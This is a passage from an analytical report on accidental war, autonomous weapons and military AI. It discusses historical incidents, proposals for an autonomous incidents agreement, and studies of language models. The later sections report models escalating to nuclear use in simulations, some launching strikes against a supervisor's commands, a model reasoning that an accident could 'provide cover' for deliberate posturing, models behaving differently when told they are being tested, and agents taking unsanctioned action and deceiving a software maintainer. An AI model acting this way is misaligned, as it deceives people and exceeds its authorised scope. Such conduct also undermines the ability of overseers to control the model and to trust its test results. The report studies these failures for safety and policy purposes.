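The total also depends heavily on the definition. Bennett's broad definition includes false alarms that reached senior leaders and ships that carried nuclear weapons into a crisis zone. The American military has a separate list of 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents, known as "Broken Arrows". Eric Schlosser thinks this list contains errors and leaves out important events (*Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). A study for Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, found that at least 1,200 nuclear weapons were involved in significant incidents between 1950 and March 1968. Most such accidents threatened people nearby and had little to do with starting a war.

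Even after an investigation, it can be unclear whether anyone acted without authority. In 1980 a repairman dropped a socket that pierced the skin of a Titan II missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, causing a leak. The missile exploded when David Livingston, one of two men sent in to deal with the leak, switched on a fan. He died of his injuries. The air force said nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, but Jeff Kennedy, who had gone in with him, strongly disputed this. A researcher counting unauthorised acts would have to decide whether Livingston had breached orders or followed a bad one.

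Bennett notes that airlines and anaesthetists have become much safer by studying their near misses. They have many more incidents to learn from than armed forces do, and hardly anyone in either field causes harm deliberately.

### What a record without an accidental war can prove

If each of *n* close calls had the same chance *p* of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be (1 – *p*)ⁿ. With Bennett's thirteen close calls and a 5% risk each time, there would be about an even chance of seeing no war. The risk per close call would have to be above 21% for the chance of no war to fall below 5%. With 100 close calls, that threshold would be 3%.

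A sceptic can therefore argue that each newly discovered near miss makes the average one look less dangerous. Sagan's supporters can reply that there were also more near misses, and that the total risk is their number multiplied by the average risk of each. In both examples, the record is equally compatible with there never having been much danger and with great luck in avoiding war when we should have expected almost three. Counting more incidents cannot settle the argument. It is more useful to ask how many more things would have had to go wrong in each incident to cause a war. Captain Savitsky's torpedo, for example, was still several steps from launch.

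Applying the same test to years gives a similar result. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. Their 77 years without a nuclear war make an annual risk above about 4% unlikely, but if the risk had been 1% a year, they would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one. A large nuclear war might also have left few survivors, so people alive today should expect to find no such war in the record even if the risk was high.

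Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, argue that "accidents don't actually cause wars" and that Taipei and Washington may weaken deterrence if they are too afraid of an accident. They are right about deterrence, since a government that backs away from every encounter invites more of them. But the record of accidents not leading to war comes from a period when leaders feared them, and that fear helped produce the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The record is a less reliable guide to what would happen if leaders stopped worrying.

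## Whether autonomous weapons would make the problem worse: the arguments

The accidents that did not lead to war happened at a time when people made almost every decision to fire. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that this human role helps keep incidents small. They accept that national leaders have "imperfect command-and-control" over their own forces. But sailors and pilots can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas autonomous weapons follow their programming even where it no longer makes sense.

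### Guidance that nobody can write out in full

The guidance in this example has two aims that can conflict. A captain may lose the territory if he never fires and start the war if he fires too readily, so he has to weigh the two risks in each encounter. Whoever programs an uncrewed ship for the same waters must weigh them in advance, for encounters nobody has seen yet. The ship could then work exactly as programmed and still do something the government would not have wanted a captain to do in the same situation.

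Horowitz and Scharre even see an advantage in people sometimes disregarding guidance that no longer seems to apply. This is only partly right, because the freedom to disregard orders, which let General Jackson refuse a bad one in Kosovo, also let General Grechko disobey a good one in Cuba.

Their remark that even the most advanced AI systems had "no ability to understand broad guidance" applied to the systems of 2021 and is now out of date. A language model in 2026 can explain in detail what "don't start a war" requires of a ship's captain. Scharre repeated the example in December 2025, in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. This time he said he did not know whether AI systems would understand the consequences as people do. "Maybe they will," he said, but he was "a little bit conservative" on this point.

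*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that a machine cannot understand an operation as a person does, but can build "a functional model" of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. In its example, an uncrewed ground vehicle works out a series of actions that nobody had programmed for that situation. This is enough for a government, provided the vehicle does what the government would have wanted.

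The difficulty is knowing in advance that it will. Scharre points out that engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but nobody has data on what a surprise attack looks like. Tests on known rules are easier to run, but when *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on the law of war and the rules of engagement, it found "critical gaps".

### Deciding before the crisis

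Programming a weapon is an extreme form of delegating decisions in advance. Horowitz and Scharre argue that leaders who use autonomous systems in a crisis limit their own choices, because they commit their forces to certain actions before they know the circumstances. In 1914, officers in the French buffer zone could judge for themselves whether an attack was "full-scale", but a rule-based machine would have needed a definition of the term.

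Leaders may also be unable to recall autonomous weapons after launching them. One reason to make a vehicle autonomous is that it can continue its mission when the enemy jams its radio, but the jamming also prevents anyone from recalling it. If a government agreed to a ceasefire, its own weapons could break it. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that human forces have also kept fighting after their governments agreed to stop. Armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812, because the news travelled too slowly.

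In this respect, a machine might be easier to stop than a human unit. A drone eventually runs out of fuel, and its designers can make it return to base after a fixed time unless it receives new orders. A provincial command in Iran with its own stock of missiles could keep attacking for much longer.

Leaders might also keep a dangerous rule that they could change. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments tighten their defence policies to look tough during negotiations and encode the policies in their drones. One violation of a boundary sets off an automated response, which violates a deeper boundary and sets off another response. Leaders who want to reverse this find it hard in practice and look weak to their own public. The scenario's ending, human extinction, is speculative, but the fear of looking weak was also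 present in the Manchuria incident.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a reason to think governments will be more careful. Leaders usually want to remain free to choose what to do when a conflict might escalate, so many warnings about AI assume they will act against their own interests. But Iran's leaders gave up much of that freedom in advance because they expected their enemies to kill them.

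### Faster than leaders can decide

Scharre's 2021 article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes a danger that would remain even if the weapons were well programmed. Machines react faster than people, so a government that requires a person to approve each shot may lose to one that does not. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". If each side automates to keep up with the other, both may end up with forces that fight faster than their leaders can decide. Two systems that react to each other within a second could exchange 600 responses in ten minutes, before most cabinets could meet.

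Scharre draws his evidence from stock markets, where programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", which are sudden, steep price changes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, but war has no regulator who could stop both sides at once.

The comparison with markets fits cyberattacks better than it fits most fighting, because missiles and drones take time to reach their targets. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, that an exchange of salvoes might last several hours, and that even a lightning invasion would take days. He thought warfare too fast for humans to manage might be 30 or 40 years away, except in cyberspace.

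More time would not always help leaders either, if they know only what the unit has told them, as Captain Rogers's headquarters did.

### The same flaw in every copy

Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that many copies of an autonomous weapon could attack the wrong targets at the same time because they share the same software. People in different units, by contrast, usually make their mistakes separately.

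The damage a faulty weapon does depends on how dangerous its task is and how long the fault lasts before somebody corrects it. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person to approve each attack, so that person can stop it after the first sign of trouble. A supervised weapon attacks unless someone intervenes, and its operator may need time to notice the fault. Nobody can correct a fully autonomous weapon in time, and in the worst case it keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition.

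Suppose a hundred human crews each have a 1% chance of wrongly firing during a crisis, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one crew will wrongly fire is 63%, but the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. If the crews are replaced by a hundred identical machines that share a flaw, and the crisis has a 1% chance of exposing it, there is a 99% chance that no machine will wrongly fire and a 1% chance that all hundred will.

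On average, each force makes one wrongful attack. The machines fail much less often, but when they do, they may fire a hundred shots instead of one. A government would find that harder to apologise for, and its opponent would be more likely to take it for the start of a war. In practice the difference is smaller, because crews with the same training and warnings tend to make similar mistakes, and identical machines may meet different conditions.

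### Malfunction or order?

If an autonomous weapon fires on another country's forces, that country has to decide whether the weapon's government meant it. Human commanders can create the same problem, as when Kennedy's advisers took Grechko's shot as a message from Moscow. But Horowitz and Scharre think autonomy makes it worse, because a weapon can work as designed and still do something no human intended. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems* lists the difficulty of telling errors from deliberate attacks as one of three main ways such systems cause escalation. American and Chinese security experts, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), warn that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network was an attack by the other government.

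Britain reportedly overheard the Russian pilots arguing during the 2022 incident over the Black Sea. If the two fighters had been autonomous, there would have been no argument to overhear. Their logs might have shown what had happened, but Russia would have had to hand them over, and Britain would have had to believe that nobody had altered them. A government that ordered an attack could also find it easier to blame software than a pilot.

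### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

To make such incidents rarer and easier to interpret, Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Governments would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps set up a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on maritime prize law, older rules for warships and privateers that acted largely on their own once at sea. Rules about behaviour could be checked more easily than limits on software, because outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance but cannot inspect its code.

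Countries could program autonomous systems to fire only if an opponent has fired at them. This rule should prevent the systems from starting a fight as long as every country adopts it and every system recognises gunfire correctly. If one system mistook a flare for gunfire, as the men on B-59's tower may have done, it would fire at an opponent that had not fired, and the rule would then allow the opponent's system to fire back.

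Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are and keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. They recognise that a government might use false markings, and that a ban would be hardest to agree on in the areas that most need one, because countries disagree about who owns those areas. States also break rules when they benefit from it. In the First World War, submarines could not obey prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft continued.

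The idea has advanced slowly. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. At a workshop for the project, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. CNAS (2024) then proposed measures for American and Chinese uncrewed systems. In 2026 Horowitz still described the agreement as a possibility and said it would work best in peacetime. He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

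The United States and China have begun to discuss related measures. In September 2026 American officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risks. But Trump and Xi Jinping then ended their summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In November the two leaders agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

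### No career, no fear, no fatigue

One argument is that autonomous weapons would eliminate the principal-agent problem, because a programmed weapon has no motives that conflict with its government's. Ishiwara, by contrast, wanted an empire in Manchuria, and later officers copied him in the hope of promotion.

Leaders who distrust their officers may find autonomous weapons attractive. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Georgetown University researchers who suggest that China is automating its forces partly because its leaders increasingly distrust their generals.

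Autonomous weapons obey whoever controls their software. Political leaders would still depend on programmers, contractors and the officers who set the targets, and a plotter among them would no longer need hundreds of soldiers to follow him. It is also less certain that a system has no aims of its own if it learned its behaviour through training instead of following written rules, and experiments are needed to test this.

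Machines do not tire or panic either. Even Horowitz and Scharre say AI systems could be "unencumbered by fear, loss aversion, commitment bias" and other human weaknesses. This would have mattered in 1962, when the Soviet air defence crews in Cuba and Captain Savitsky were exhausted.

The best practical argument for autonomy at sea is probably that an uncrewed ship can absorb a first attack, which the US Navy did not want its captains in the Persian Gulf to do. A government can accept losing a ship with nobody on board, so it can wait for clear evidence of an attack, and the ship is less likely to shoot down an airliner.

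However, removing the crew can also remove restraints on the use of force. The Forge argues that leaders take more aggressive actions when fewer of their own people are at risk, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the deaths of soldiers as a political barrier to war. Fear can restrain officers too. General Jackson refused to confront the Russians partly because he feared what might follow.

### Rules and records

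Governments can hold a machine to a rule more strictly than they can hold an officer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, proposes turning rules of engagement and the commander's intent into software that checks each engagement before the system acts. Some kinds of attack would need permission from several officers' separate locks, so one compromised component could not authorise force. The extra locks would bring back the always/never dilemma. Scharre thinks AI could ease that dilemma in nuclear forces, if governments use the technology well, by making the weapons both safer and more reliable.

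Programming a weapon would also require more precise orders. The Joint Chiefs never told MacArthur how wide his border zone was, but a program would have needed a figure. But Washington was vague partly on purpose, and a government that avoids a decision when it instructs a general may well leave the same decision to a programmer.

Machines can also record what they detect and do, as the Vincennes's systems did on data tapes. Nobody has a comparable record of what Savitsky and Arkhipov said on B-59. Near misses would be easier to count if governments collected such records. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has proposed a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Governments could still keep the records secret. A log may also show what a system did without showing why. Scharre warns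 that an AI system's explanation may not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

### Lindsay on institutions

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that armed forces can automate as much of war as either side of this debate assumes. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he distinguishes prediction from judgement. A program can predict rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also requires a judgement about how much you mind getting wet.

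Automation therefore works best where an organisation has plenty of data on similar cases and agrees on what it wants. Companies often meet both conditions, because laws, standards and routines make their world fairly predictable. Armed forces meet them less often. Wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies deliberately change their behaviour, and people within a government disagree about its aims.

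Lindsay expects AI to be most useful for routine work such as logistics and administration. He also thinks it will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less", because somebody has to supply the data, repair the systems and adjust them when the enemy does something new. If he is right, autonomous weapons will change which people stand between the leader and the weapon, but they will not give leaders direct control over each shot.

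AI has advanced greatly since 2023, so Lindsay's doubts about what machines can predict are now less convincing than his point about judgement. Even a perfect predictor could not have worked out what "Japan" wanted in Manchuria in 1931, because the cabinet and many army officers wanted different things. His argument also suggests that peacetime patrols suit automation better than war does, since air routes, timetables and transponder codes give a machine regular patterns to work with. But those patterns are least reliable at the start of a crisis.

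### When military AI stabilises a crisis

Horowitz tries to explain when AI would make a crisis safer and when it would not. He writes mainly about nuclear weapons and calls a situation stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first. AI could add to that pressure by helping one country find another's missiles. AI could also reduce the pressure, because a program that detects a launch sooner gives leaders more time to check for a false alarm.

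The risk depends largely on whether people trust a system as much as it deserves. Horowitz expects them to trust a new system too much at first and stop looking for its errors, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. After it disappoints them, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, and ignore useful warnings. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance, and AI is then most likely to be useful. The danger is greatest when people are so enthusiastic about a system that they put it into service before its developers have fixed its faults.

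Horowitz still expects automation to appeal most to countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States.

Horowitz also expects armed forces to be careful because they want weapons that work. They surely want such weapons but do not always get them. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines accidents including the Vincennes shootdown and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and argues that officials' and contractors' decisions about software had made the operators likely to fail. Horowitz says there is too little evidence to test his theory, because countries have only begun to put AI into their nuclear forces.

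### The seven cases with a machine in the officer's place

One way to test these arguments is to imagine that, in each of the seven incidents, a rule-following machine with the same orders and information had replaced the person who acted. The machine does what its orders say and has no aims of its own. The table gives this report's own judgment of whether the machine would have avoided the incident, repeated it or produced a different one. Some of these judgments depend on details that nobody knows.

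| Incident | Orders and information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1931 | Do not conquer territory, but defend the railway | Avoided if the machine replaced the plotters; repeated if it replaced their troops |
| Korea, 1950 | Keep American troops away from the Chinese border | Avoided, once somebody had set the distance |
| Cuba, 1962 (U-2) | Do not fire on American aircraft without Pliev's order | Avoided |
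| Cuba, 1962 (B-59) | Written rule: no nuclear torpedo without an order from Moscow. Spoken rule, as one captain remembered it: also if the enemy holes the hull | Avoided under the written rule; uncertain under the spoken one |
| Persian Gulf, 1988 | Fire at hostile intent, and assume that aircraft from Iran are enemies | Avoided or repeated, depending on how programmers defined hostile intent |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Block the runway | Different: the machine would have blocked it |
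| Black Sea, 2022 | "You have the target" | Avoided, if only a fixed code allowed it to fire |
| Iran, 2026 | Follow general instructions issued in advance | Repeated |

The case for autonomous weapons is strongest where an officer broke a clear order. An autonomous weapon would have let the U-2 fly home, because Pliev had not given permission to fire. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure more autonomy would have made the Cuban missile crisis safer. More autonomy probably would have helped with the U-2 shot and the torpedo. His doubt is more convincing for the rest of the crisis, because Soviet crews also had orders to fire if American aircraft attacked, and a machine might have mistaken low-flying reconnaissance jets for attackers.

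In Manchuria, the effect of using autonomous weapons would have depended on whom they replaced. A machine in Ishiwara's place would not have plotted the attack. But most of the soldiers who took Mukden had no part in the plot and attacked because their officers told them to. Machines in their place would have obeyed the same orders and, unlike the soldiers, could not have questioned who had really blown up the railway.

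If a machine that followed orders literally had been in MacArthur's place and had been given Zhou Enlai's warning, it would have stopped even earlier, at the 38th parallel, as the September directive required. Truman would have had to change the order to get the advance he wanted.

Aboard the Vincennes, a machine using the ship's data would not have reported that the airliner was diving. But Rogers held fire when the airliner crossed the 20-mile limit he had set, and a machine programmed to fire at that limit would have shot it down earlier.

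The two pilots over the Black Sea apparently heard the same words but disagreed about what they meant, whereas two copies of one program would probably have agreed. If the program required a fixed code before firing, neither aircraft would have fired, but if it interpreted ordinary speech and got it wrong, both might have.

The test is somewhat biased in favor of machines, because an officer who breaks an order attracts more attention than one who quietly ignores a bad order. Stanislav Petrov is a famous exception. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He distrusted the new satellites, the ground radars detected nothing, and he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight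 on clouds as launches.

Programmers could have decided in advance to require confirmation from radar, but they might not have thought of Petrov's last reason. When the interviewer from 80,000 Hours suggested that a modern AI system might have judged as well as Petrov, Scharre replied, "They might, maybe. But how reliably would be the question." Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even.

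## What automated weapons and AI agents have done with their instructions

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British aircraft, killing the two airmen aboard. The crew had trusted their computer, which Stanislav Petrov had refused to do almost twenty years earlier. They operated a Patriot battery, a set of radars, computers and launchers that protects ground troops from missiles and aircraft. Patriots shot down a second allied aircraft during the invasion, killing one more person.

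### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. Missiles of this type home in on radars. The crew's equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but no answer came. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

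The software had worked as programmed when it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, based on its flight path and the lack of an identification signal. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a jet coming in to land met them. The British investigators thought the programmers should have considered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

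The crew had about a minute to decide and few ways to check. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. A transponder without power might not have answered that code either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider view of the airspace. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

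FlightGlobal (2004) describes the system as operating in "autonomous mode". This means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, but people still made the decision to fire.

American investigators found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will fail in any war, and a system that may treat an aircraft that sends no transponder signal as a missile needs another way to tell the two apart.

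In April a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in his F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the operators of two batteries and a command centre all mistook his plane for an Iraqi missile. Having three teams check a target adds little if each simply accepts a computer's answer. Sagan similarly warned that a second officer adds nothing if he approves whatever the first approved.

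Aboard the Vincennes in 1988, the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the Aegis system had measured it correctly. In Kuwait, the crew accepted an incorrect result from the software. Requiring a person to approve each shot is a safeguard only if that person has the time, information and training to refuse.

### RAND's game of machines and people

Researchers have used war games to study what might happen if both sides relied on autonomous systems. RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known example in 2020. In its scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in East Asia, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons.

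In an account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The bewildered American players saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank a Japanese cargo ship with nobody on board. When the Americans and Japanese sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, and declared victory after the fleets withdrew.

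Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". She also said that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Japanese account better supports two other explanations. The Americans could not work out what China's AI was trying to achieve, and sinking an uncrewed ship seemed a minor step to the side that did it. Human players, not machines, appear to have decided to sink the crewed submarine, which led to the missile attack.

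On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines did much of the fighting. China left more decisions to machines but still had crews in the field. RAND considers China's arrangement more dangerous because people die from the machines' mistakes. The American and Japanese arrangement was safer but left the initiative to China.

This was a single game with imaginary AI systems, so it is better evidence of how people react to puzzling moves by machines than of what the machines would do.

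### Language models in command

Since 2023, researchers have been able to test real AI systems in the role of a country's leader. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, a standard way of making models follow instructions. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

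Another early game had the opposite result. In December 2023, human players at George Mason University played China against two American security councils, one human and one AI. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the AI council was more cautious, and China invaded only when it faced the AI. A more cautious AI is therefore not always safer if its opponent notices the caution.

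All of those models are now obsolete, but tests in 2025 found some of the same problems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had models choose targets in simulated conflicts. Every model chose some civilian targets, and did so more often as the simulation went on. A study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues bears more directly on unauthorised action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that some models in that study's simulations launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not remove the risk.

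#### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession to the other side. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which models did 45 times, about 7% of all choices.

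GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a model that shows restraint in a test without time pressure may not do so in a crisis.

Payne also built loss of control into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate miscommunication, unauthorised action or a technical fault. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out nuclear war.

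Like Kennedy's advisers after the U-2 was lost over Cuba, the opponents saw the act but not whether anyone had meant it. The side that had the accident did not always want to clear up the confusion. In one game, Claude reasoned privately that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Khrushchev, by contrast, tried to prevent another shot after General Grechko's.

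The refusal to concede is the most worrying result, but it is hard to interpret. Every game had a winner, decided largely by territory, so conceding made little sense for a model playing to win. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities and described one leader as unpredictable. No people played the game, so we don't know how often they would have backed down. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

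#### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used written scenarios instead of a game, which allowed a much larger sample. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either.

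Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in between 8% and 22%. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since real countries have different nuclear policies.

The most important result for political control is that the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

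This inconsistency complicates the argument that identical machines will all make the same mistake. Two copies of a language model might have disagreed about what "you have the target" meant, as the two Russian pilots did. Part of the inconsistency comes from the test, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets a model's answers vary at random. An armed force could reduce the randomness, but it still wouldn't know whether the consistent answer was a good one.

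Small changes in wording can also affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent posed the same nuclear decision to nine models in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

The multiple-choice questions in Jensen and colleagues' study leave out much of what a real adviser would suggest, such as asking for more information or consulting allies. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models picked it 19% of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study also has no human answers for comparison, and experts might well disagree with one another too.

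#### One sentence about being tested

All these studies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) checked this with 20 current models. Chupilkin asked each model to take the role of a country's leader and rate its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

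That sentence cut the average score for willingness to fight from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 afterward. This was mainly because success and public support had less effect, since the effect of civilian deaths did not consistently increase.

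The models resemble the officers in Feaver's theory, who behave differently if they expect to be caught shirking, though Chupilkin says his result does not show deception. A model may treat the sentence as a hint about what kind of answer the user wants. Either way, a defence ministry faces the same practical problem, since a weapon could pass its safety tests partly because they looked like tests. Chupilkin's cue was unusually blunt, so a subtler one might change the answers less.

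### Agents that went beyond their instructions

A questionnaire records what a language model recommends, but a model can also act when it runs as an AI agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In 2026, agents from leading companies repeatedly did things that nobody had authorised. None of these agents was a weapon or was working for an armed force.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may not intend any real harm. The incident resembles one in 1950, when American pilots strafed a Soviet airfield because they thought they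 were over North Korea.

That explanation fits a British case from the same month less well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of agents that had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

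In October the UK AI Security Institute published a study of why this had happened, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The study focused on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

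So the model could judge the act correctly and still carry it out. The debate over autonomous weapons has often focused on whether a machine can understand a broad instruction such as "don't start a war", but in this case understanding did not prevent the act.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is encouraging. But their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, and Chupilkin's experiment makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

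The institute changed its testing procedures after the incident, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). It also warned that a model can cause harm even if nobody misuses it, because agents can "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope".

#### What carries over to weapons

The comparison of the seven incidents with a rule-following machine assumed that the machine would follow its orders and had no aims of its own. That assumption is reasonable for a Patriot battery's software but much less safe for a weapon run by a language model. If a rule-based system had guarded the missile sites in Cuba, with orders to keep them secret and never to fire without General Pliev's permission, it would have let the U-2 fly home. An agent that behaved as Mythos 5 did in the British test might have fired without permission.

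The obvious remedy is to put the restriction somewhere the agent can't access. A missile that physically cannot launch without a code is safer than one that relies on a software instruction not to launch. This works better for "do not fire" than for "do not fire at airliners", because a lock cannot distinguish an airliner from a fighter.

In some ways, the danger is also smaller than these incidents suggest. The British institute had removed safeguards to find out what the agents could do, and most weapons would give an agent far fewer tools than the open internet does. But war would put agents in untested situations, under the kind of time pressure that changed GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games.

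### Weapons in use and the rules for them

Armed forces already use weapons with some of this autonomy. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from public data up to 2024. They include Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Russia has used the Lancet widely in Ukraine, and it reportedly has some ability to choose targets on its own. Ukraine has fielded the Saker Scout drone, and Turkey has fielded the Kargu.

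Lists like this are a better guide to what armed forces own than to how they use it. The same drone may need a person's approval to attack on one mission and attack by itself on the next, and outsiders usually cannot tell which happened. Some of the most important systems also fire no weapons. Israel's Lavender and Gospel process data to identify targets, and people then decide whether to attack. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that both have been used in active conflicts. As with the Patriot crews, the question is whether the person who approves the target has any real chance to disagree.

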